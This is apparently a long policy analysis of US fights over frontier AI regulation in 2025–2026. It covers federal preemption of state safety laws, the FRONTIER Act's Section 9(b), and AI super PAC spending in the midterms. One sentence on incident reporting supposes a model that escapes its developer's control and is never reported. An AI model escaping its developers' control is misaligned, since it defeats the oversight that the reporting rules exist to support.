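A wider dispute helps the weaker side only if some authority can settle it, as Schattschneider pointed out. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois have. If Congress forbids state rules and then can't agree on its own, more people can join the dispute, but no public authority can act on it. The developer then decides alone, much as it would if the dispute had stayed private.

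A safety law is much more likely to pass somewhere if its supporters can try many legislatures. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5 per cent chance of passing one in a given year, and Congress has a 10 per cent chance. If the states act independently, the chance that at least one of them passes a law is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A ban on state laws would leave only the 10 per cent chance in Congress. These figures are invented, and the true gap is probably smaller because states copy one another and hear from the same lobbyists. But one state's law is often enough, because anyone can read a safety plan that a developer publishes to satisfy California.

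A federal law that replaces state rules with its own duties doesn't have this effect, because it only moves the decision to the federal level. Much of the fight since 2025 has been over how much federal regulation would replace the state rules Congress preempted.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rule to replace them. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to accept the ban, while Anthropic publicly opposed it.

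State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans also objected publicly, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

A senator who disliked the moratorium might have accepted it to get the hundreds of other provisions in the budget bill. A separate vote on the moratorium forced every senator to take a public position on it, and almost nobody wanted to defend it. A second attempt to pass it, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

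### Pressure without a statute

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from federal broadband money not needed for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats, state attorneys general and some of Trump's own supporters resisted it.

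An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the signing. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The threat to broadband money depends less on a judge, because a legislator may drop an AI bill to avoid risking rural internet service before anyone sues or votes.

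The administration acted more directly in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have required companies with popular chatbots to have plans to protect children, and allowed whistleblowers to sue over retaliation. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

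On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the administration "helped stop" it, which is fair because other factors may also have contributed. The letter doesn't show whether any developer had asked the administration to send it.

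In this case, national involvement made the dispute smaller. A federal office wrote to one state politician, and legislators who might have debated the bill never voted on it. The letter did become public. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so his AI bill evidently didn't ruin his standing with his party's voters.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending, not with frontier safety. xAI sued over the law in its own name, and the Justice Department also sued. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a version based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

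The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed its start. The case also makes it harder to say who counts as weak. xAI has far more money than most of the people the law protected, but it appealed to another authority when it faced a Colorado law it disliked, as Schattschneider expected a losing party to do.

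### The Great American AI Act

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more demanding proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

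In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo audits by federally licensed private organisations. The audit section of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) expires after three years unless Congress renews it. Developers would have a year to arrange the first audit and would then need one every six months, so each might face four or five before the requirement expired. States would regain their powers when the federal audits ended.

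The draft's distinction between developing a model and using it is hard to apply. A state law forbidding chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, appears to regulate use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could then argue that the law regulates development. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court".

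Even readers of the draft disagreed about its effect on existing laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315, while Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill doesn't distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them.

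Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two trade associations among the draft's supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Their support doesn't show where any individual developer stood. The opponents were easier to identify:

- Public Citizen, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the digital rights group Public Knowledge criticised the preemption clause.
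- Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun advertising in Massachusetts before the draft came out, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.
- The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this took them a few hours.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so it was no obvious ally either. Charlie Bullock, the legal analyst who later assessed Anthropic's draft, thought the House draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

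### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills, partly because the whole package would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. On 23 July they introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

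- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to government about safety incidents

States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children from AI systems and set conditions for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the preemption clause is aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

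The clause in Section 9 is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it would last until Congress changed it. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was still attacking a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies more strongly to Section 9.

A court would have to decide what "new" means in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The official summary suggests that existing laws such as SB 53 would be preempted, but a state could argue that an obligation already in force isn't new.

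The clause on incidents also covers more than the federal duties that replace it. The Act's list of reportable incidents concerns frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Section 9 covers incidents involving any "AI model" and applies to developers of any size. If a model below the threshold escaped its developer's control, the developer might have no federal duty to report the incident, and no state could require a report. The gap could grow as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation, because the Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

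Congress would offer more in exchange than it did in 2025. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly outside audit. The largest would also have to give a licensed verifier continuing access. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable 90-day periods. California's SB 53 gives no state official this power.

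The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the progress but objected that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the states in the same three areas.

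### One state law under four versions

A hypothetical state law requires developers to report near misses, such as a chatbot that almost helped someone make a poison. It also requires them to hire an outside auditor every two years, publish a summary of their training data, and give parents control over children's use of chatbots.

| Part of the state law | Moratorium (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Floor preemption, November 2026 |
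|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Blocked for ten years | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives if stricter than the federal duty |
| Audit every two years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Gives way to the yearly federal audit |
| Training-data summary | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
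| Parental controls | Blocked for ten years | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

The training-data rule shows how much the sponsors narrowed the clause between June and July. Trahan's office had said the June draft would displace a similar California law, AB 2013. Section 9 now covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk, and a list of data sources usually doesn't.

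The last column is based on a summary Trahan released on 19 November. It turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the column shows how a floor normally works rather than how a court would interpret her text.

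Under a federal floor, safety groups that lost in Congress could still seek stronger rules from states such as Utah or Ohio, but developers that lost there could not get weaker rules from a friendly state. Companies would be guaranteed a minimum standard but could still face up to 50 sets of state additions, so it is doubtful that a floor would give them what they wanted from preemption.

Someone also has to decide which law is stronger. If a state requires audits every two years, less often than the federal law does, but also covers smaller developers, its law is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. A judge could compare the laws as a whole, compare them clause by clause, or decide separately for each company which law is stronger. Unless the federal law specifies which comparison to use, companies and states may spend years litigating the question.

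Amodei endorsed a floor eleven days after Trahan's summary. By then the bill's Democratic sponsor had already changed position and Democrats were about to take over the House, so he may simply have been recognising the bill's likely direction.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a single rule is that companies can otherwise face contradictory duties. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. He gave the example of laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States might also define an AI product differently, so that a company couldn't tell which rules applied to its product.

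The frontier AI laws have created fewer conflicting requirements so far. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company that meets the shorter one complies with both. It still has to fill in two forms, which is inconvenient and adds cost.

Schruers also argued that inconsistent laws burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from difficult states. This is plausible for a law like Colorado's, which covered many companies, but less relevant to SB 53, which has an exemption for smaller developers. Differing state laws are a bigger risk for a start-up that uses AI to screen job applicants than for Google, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to help the start-up because it leaves the regulation of AI users to the states.

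Some risks cross state borders. A pathogen designed with a model in Nevada could spread to every other state, so states have the same reason to free ride as companies do and will tend to regulate too little. This is a good reason for a federal minimum but a poor one for a federal maximum. Fiefia, who wants to keep most AI law with the states, agreed that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

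In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the industry group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which he expected because businesses would adopt AI faster.

Federal taxes take roughly 17 per cent of national income, so 561 billion dollars in revenue requires about 3.3 trillion dollars of extra output over the decade, or around 1 per cent of what the American economy produces in that time. The result depends on Wagener's own assumptions that state laws slow adoption, that slower adoption reduces productivity by a certain amount, and that the lost output would have been taxed. If state laws slow adoption half as much as he assumed, most of the savings would roughly halve.

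His estimate also covers state AI laws in general. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most had nothing to do with frontier safety. A rule that makes five developers report near misses is unlikely to stop a small business from buying scheduling software, so the 600 billion figure is very little help in estimating what Section 9(b) would be worth.

### Experiment and speed

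Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and the June draft is a fairly good example. Hendrix cites DLA Piper's view that the draft's rules for developers drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could see what those states had tried before it wrote anything. Utah's legislators are now considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. If Utah chooses badly, the other states can learn from its mistake with little harm to themselves, whereas a mistake in a federal law affects everyone until Congress corrects it.

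Congress has moved slowly. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their draft into a bill, a pace supporters praised as remarkably fast. In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He called the process "frustratingly slow".

States can legislate too quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later. Companies had already spent money preparing for the first version, although supporters of state experimentation can argue that the state learned from it.

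As a compromise, Butler proposed on the December panel that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, then let courts deal with any direct conflict. Courts already set aside a state law when a company can't obey both it and a federal law, even if Congress has written no preemption clause. If the federal standard were as strong as the strictest state's, few states would have reason to add to it, and companies would get most of the uniformity they ask for. But they would also face the strictest rules everywhere, which CCIA probably doesn't want.

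### The bill in early December

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version adds duties covering AI systems that help to build better ones. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

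Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about most things on their panel, but none expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. The July text of Section 9(b) would void the bill's main duties, while a federal floor would preserve any that are stricter than the federal requirements. Neither is in force, so Utah's legislators will decide whether to pass the bill, though another letter from the White House could influence them.

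## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Legislators who consider bills like Fiefia's also have to win elections. In 2026, people on both sides of the AI industry spent heavily to influence which candidates won, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Some of the richest investors in AI paid for advertisements aimed at ordinary voters, which fits poorly with Schattschneider's theory that the stronger side will keep a dispute small.

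### When strong interests go to the public

*Outside Lobbying* (1998), by the political scientist Ken Kollman, examines why interest groups appeal to the public as well as to legislators. An appeal can show legislators that their voters already care about an issue, and it can make more voters care. Both are easier for a group whose position is popular. A rich group with an unpopular position can afford advertisements, but if they draw more attention to the issue, many of the people who notice will take the other side. This suggests that strong groups appeal to the public when they expect to win its support, and that an unpopular industry will try to talk about other issues.

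Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen described another method in "Are We All Amazon Primed?" (2020). People who use a company's service every day tend to resist rules that threaten it, which makes politicians reluctant to regulate. In 2015, when New York considered a limit on ride-hailing cars, Uber changed its app to show customers the long waits it predicted under the mayor's plan, and the city shelved the limit. Culpepper and Thelen thought customers could stop siding with a company if a scandal made them think as citizens instead.

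The largest AI developers have enough users to try rallying them against regulation, as Uber did, but this is less likely to work against safety rules. Uber customers notice when they can't get a car, but chatbot users would hardly notice whether a developer had tested its model for help with biological weapons, so they have little reason to fight a law that requires the test. Many users may also dislike the industry. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, cited a poll in which only 32 per cent of Americans felt confident about AI and 17 per cent wanted to see more of it in everyday life. In the midterms, the industry's main political groups relied on a few large donors.

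### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, initially the larger of the two networks, launched in August 2025 to push for light federal regulation that overrides state law. Its wealthy investors had just suffered two serious defeats, when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July. Safety advocates and state legislators had already made the dispute public, so the launch is weak evidence that powerful parties are the first to bring disputes to the public.

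*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites filings showing that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. These gifts total $75 million, close to the figure that the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project found, according to Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*.

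*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Pledges and gifts to affiliated organisations could account for the difference. One affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

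OpenAI has said that it isn't spending on super PACs itself. Brockman gave his own money, which is a real legal distinction, but OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, so the separation was not complete (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Meta acted more directly by setting up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

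A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules. Anthropic announced a donation of 20 million dollars in February 2026 and complained of the "vast resources" on the other side, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic later gave more, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it supplied half of the 80 million dollars raised by the network's non-profit, Public First Action.

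*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the non-profit from spending its gift on elections. Such a condition has less effect than it seems to. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on general campaigning. If a company gives it $20 million for general campaigning only, the group can spend the original $40 million on elections and still campaign as planned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. Other donors to the non-profit remain anonymous, which is uncomfortable for a group that asks AI companies to be more transparent.

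| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Candidates it backs | Both parties, through Think Big (Democrats) and American Mission (Republicans) | Both parties, through one super PAC for each |
| Total spending | At least 54 million dollars | Over 63 million dollars |

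The spending totals come from NDTV Profit.

Several smaller groups also wanted tougher rules. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent more than a million dollars opposing candidates. One of its targets, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost his seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group supported, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Individual safety advocates besides Amodei helped fund Public First, according to NDTV Profit.

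These donors are the patrons that Walker's theory predicted, and they gave the safety movement enough money to match the industry's investors. But the movement's largest known patron is a frontier developer, so a dispute between the industry and its critics can also look like a dispute between two groups of AI companies.

### What a war chest is for

Both networks learned from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent nearly $200 million around the 2024 elections and helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrencies. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and hired its former spokesman, Josh Vlasto, as one of two leaders. The strategy was to raise a very large sum, announce it, punish a few opponents and support friendly candidates in both parties.

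A super PAC can deter legislators without spending its money. Suppose it has $100 million and a campaign against one legislator costs $8 million, so it can pay for 12 campaigns. If ten legislators are considering sponsoring a testing bill, each has to expect a campaign. If all ten back down, the super PAC still has its $100 million and can make the same threat next year. But if 60 legislators sponsor the bill together, it can target only one in five of them. The threat works best on legislators who act alone, which gives sponsors a good reason to recruit others before announcing a bill.

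Spending on the other side also weakens the threat. A legislator who expects 8 million dollars to be spent against her and nothing for her may drop the bill, but she may go ahead if she also expects 15 million in support. Public First can therefore help its cause even in races its candidates lose, as long as other legislators see that it will defend them.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If it succeeded, the result would be what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. This would be hard to document, because a legislator who quietly abandons a bill leaves no vote to count and is unlikely to admit fearing a super PAC.

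### Advertisements that left out AI

The Los Angeles Times found that both networks mostly avoided AI in their advertisements. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. It called him a Trump conservative and mentioned "promoting American technology investment" and competition with China, but not AI. An advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, said she stood up to "big pharma", and one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted President Trump's praise of her. The newspaper also found that, with one large exception, the networks avoided fighting each other in the same races.

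Kollman's reasoning explains why Leading the Future's advertisements often left AI out. Its position was unpopular, so drawing attention to it would have been foolish. That reasoning doesn't explain why Public First, whose position was popular, often left AI out too. The likely reason is that very few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI, and an advertisement about the president's endorsement or drug prices wins more votes in a primary. Each network could help elect somebody who agreed with it without persuading any voter about AI.

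Such campaigning brings more money and advertising into an election without drawing more people into the dispute over AI. In Schattschneider's account, the crowd changes a fight by taking sides, which it can't do if nobody tells it what the fight is about. A voter who chose Maloy because Trump liked her was not taking a side on safety rules. However, the winner and her colleagues know who paid for the advertisements, so most of this money was spent on a public election to gain influence with legislators in private.

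Reporters and opponents can expose what super PACs conceal. Super PACs must disclose their spending, so a candidate can find out who is attacking him and say so. When Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target, Bores told reporters that the industry sounded "terrified". The group's spending thus made the dispute more public than it would otherwise have been.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Weigel reported in November 2025 that Bores had been far behind the leading candidates when Leading the Future targeted him, and that the attack had boosted his campaign.

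Leading the Future mentioned AI in this race but did not attack the idea of safety rules. Its advertisements presented Bores as untrustworthy because a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, had spent $100,000 to support him in 2022. One included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", which implies that someone should be shaping it. Public First's advertisement praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act and holding large technology companies to account.

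By early June, each network had spent more than $7.5 million on the race. Public First roughly doubled its spending in the last weeks, to about $15 million, while Leading the Future finished at just over $8 million. Another group, Dream NYC, spent at least $1.7 million supporting Bores. Its two largest backers were safety specialists, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

Bores finished second in the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had removed the candidate it wanted to punish, but the seat was going to someone who might well vote the same way. The result is also poor evidence of what spending 8 million dollars can achieve, because Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents and he ended the race better known than he began it.

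Other legislators could draw different lessons from the race. The candidate, who had written a safety bill, faced 8 million dollars of hostile advertising and lost, but he also attracted 15 million dollars of support and national press coverage, and he finished a respectable second. In November, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Their wins make it harder to believe that writing an AI law ends a political career.

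Leading the Future also lost some support over the race. OpenAI employees objected strongly to it, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Staff had more leverage over him than Google's employees had over the Nimbus contract, since no contract bound him to donate. In October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. The network can deter legislators only if they believe it will have money to spend in future races, and two public refusals within a few weeks must have weakened that belief.

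### Why the spending totals differ

Reported totals for AI money in the 2026 midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million, but they count different things. The largest, from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines money from the crypto and AI industries. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave, whether or not the groups that received the money had spent it.

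| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50.7 million dollars | The two networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |
| 79 million dollars | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| 117 million dollars | The two networks' total spending (54 plus 63 million) | NDTV Profit |
| Over 180 million dollars | Gifts to AI super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, up to late September | Campaign Legal Center |
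| 250 million dollars | Spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries together | White |

The second and third totals are the hardest to reconcile, because the $79 million total is smaller despite covering more groups. But it covers only congressional races, so it omits spending such as the $2 million that Leading the Future put into Florida's governor's race. Leading the Future's own figures also leave a gap, since it spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, leaving almost $17 million of its $54 million unexplained. State races, running costs and issue advertisements probably make up much of the difference.

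Adding up different groups' spending can also double-count money that one group transfers to another, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a committee that supported Wiener.

The $79 million figure is the best of these for most comparisons because it covers one industry and one kind of election. None of these figures is large by the standards of 2026. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer but has many other political interests, personally put more than $445 million into the midterms.

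### Win rates and influence

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 per cent) won in November. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit counted the results. Of the 17 candidates Public First supported, 10 (59 per cent) won. Yet Public First's leaders celebrated the election as a crushing defeat for the industry, and most independent accounts treated Leading the Future as the loser.

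Leading the Future's 41 wins are no evidence of influence, mainly because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It should expect 38 wins from the first set and four from the second, or 42 out of 48 (88 per cent), even if its money has no effect. These odds are invented, but the result is very close to the real one.

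White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and thinks groups use it partly to improve their record. Her figures for the spring, in *Election results*, show the same effect. They cover 88 seats where cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money in a primary and both parties' nominees were now on the ballot. The groups got what they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of their money went to the winning side, because they did worse in the races where they spent more.

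The cryptocurrency and AI industries appear to have done very badly in close races, but the results provide little evidence about AI. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money, and the side those groups favoured had lost nine. Almost 75 million dollars had gone to losing campaigns, including about 64 million from cryptocurrency groups in a single Ohio race, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

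Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. White gives a lower figure for AI money in the race, nearly $4.1 million.

The national swing to the Democrats affected both networks. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, although its position on AI was popular. Republicans who lost with AI money behind them would quite possibly have lost without it, and Democrats in safe seats would have won anyway. In a Montana primary, Al Olszewski blamed his defeat on $877,000 of advertising from Leading the Future's network, but he lost by 30 points, and advertising probably did not make that much difference.

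To measure the effect of super PAC money, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates who did and didn't benefit from it, and track how the winners voted. Candidates may still disagree with a super PAC network that supports them. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won. Byron Donalds accepted the network's help in the Florida governor's race and then supported state AI regulation, which its donors oppose.

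Influence may also show only in legislation that never passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", the number needed to end debate on most bills. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 senators, even after many defeats elsewhere. To pass one, Public First needs a majority in the House, 60 senators and a president who will sign it. A few grateful members of Congress in key positions could help Leading the Future more than a much larger group would help Public First.

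### What voters thought of AI

Polls from the campaign appear to contradict one another until the questions are set side by side:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Will AI do more to harm society or to help it? | Two-thirds said harm |
| National exit polling | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote? | 56 per cent called them "crucial" or "a major factor" |
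| Quinnipiac, autumn | Would a candidate's support for stricter guardrails on AI make you more likely to vote for them? | Nearly three-quarters said yes |
| New York Times and Siena, October | What is the most important issue in deciding your vote for Congress? | Under 1 per cent named AI and data centres |
| Gallup | How do 11 issues rank in importance? | AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of climate change |

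The questions are paraphrased. The Quinnipiac result comes from WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), and the last two results come from the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato favours light regulation, but the polls it cites are independent of it.

The first three questions ask about AI alone, so a voter can express concern without giving anything up. To express concern in the fourth, a voter has to choose AI over the economy. The exit polls, for example, let voters call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten said so of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), well above the 56 per cent for AI.

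The second question also combines AI with data centres, so a voter who worried about her electricity bill and one who feared an engineered pandemic would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against having a data centre nearby, including most Republicans, and Democratic candidates in Ohio and Texas built campaigns on this opposition. It is therefore unclear how much of the 56 per cent reflects support for frontier safety rules.

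Voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose Democrats. The issue may have influenced their votes, but it is equally possible that people who had already chosen a Democrat heard more about data centres and gave the issue as one of their reasons. CBS News emphasised the economy and disapproval of Trump in explaining the Democrats' victory.

Politicians seem to have noticed well before November that voters ranked the issue low. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6 per cent placed AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. The election may have changed some minds. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued afterwards that members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's spending.

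Both views can be right, because they apply to different situations. Under Culpepper's theory, organised business has considerable influence over the details of a bill when hardly anyone ranks the issue first. But opinion on AI is lopsided, so a politician whom an opponent publicly ties to the industry may suffer politically, as Graham perhaps did. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their influence hidden, which their critics have a reason to expose.

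### The retreat from contested races

After the Bores primary, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

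Critics thought the public had scared the industry off. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that opposes corporate influence, told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted Leading the Future's support. The network instead said that money has more effect in primaries, where few voters know the candidates and a group can still shape what they think about AI policy.

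The network's explanation has some merit, since a million dollars buys more attention in a primary than in a Senate race already full of advertisements. It also fits Public First's own withdrawal from most general elections, reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First held the popular position, so it can't have withdrawn for fear of voters. But saving money for primaries doesn't explain why Leading the Future put most of the 10 million dollars it decided to spend in the autumn into races where it could not change the result. Giving to safe winners makes sense as a way to gain access to them afterwards with little risk of an embarrassing defeat.

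The South Carolina race was an exception to the retreat. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, joined it there in the last weeks of the campaign. The two groups may have thought the seat was safer than it was, since Graham's loss surprised nearly everyone.

### What the new majorities have promised

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the House majority to make it "a top priority" to protect Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and won her primary with Public First's help, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Before the election, House progressives introduced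 a resolution against any government bailout of AI companies.

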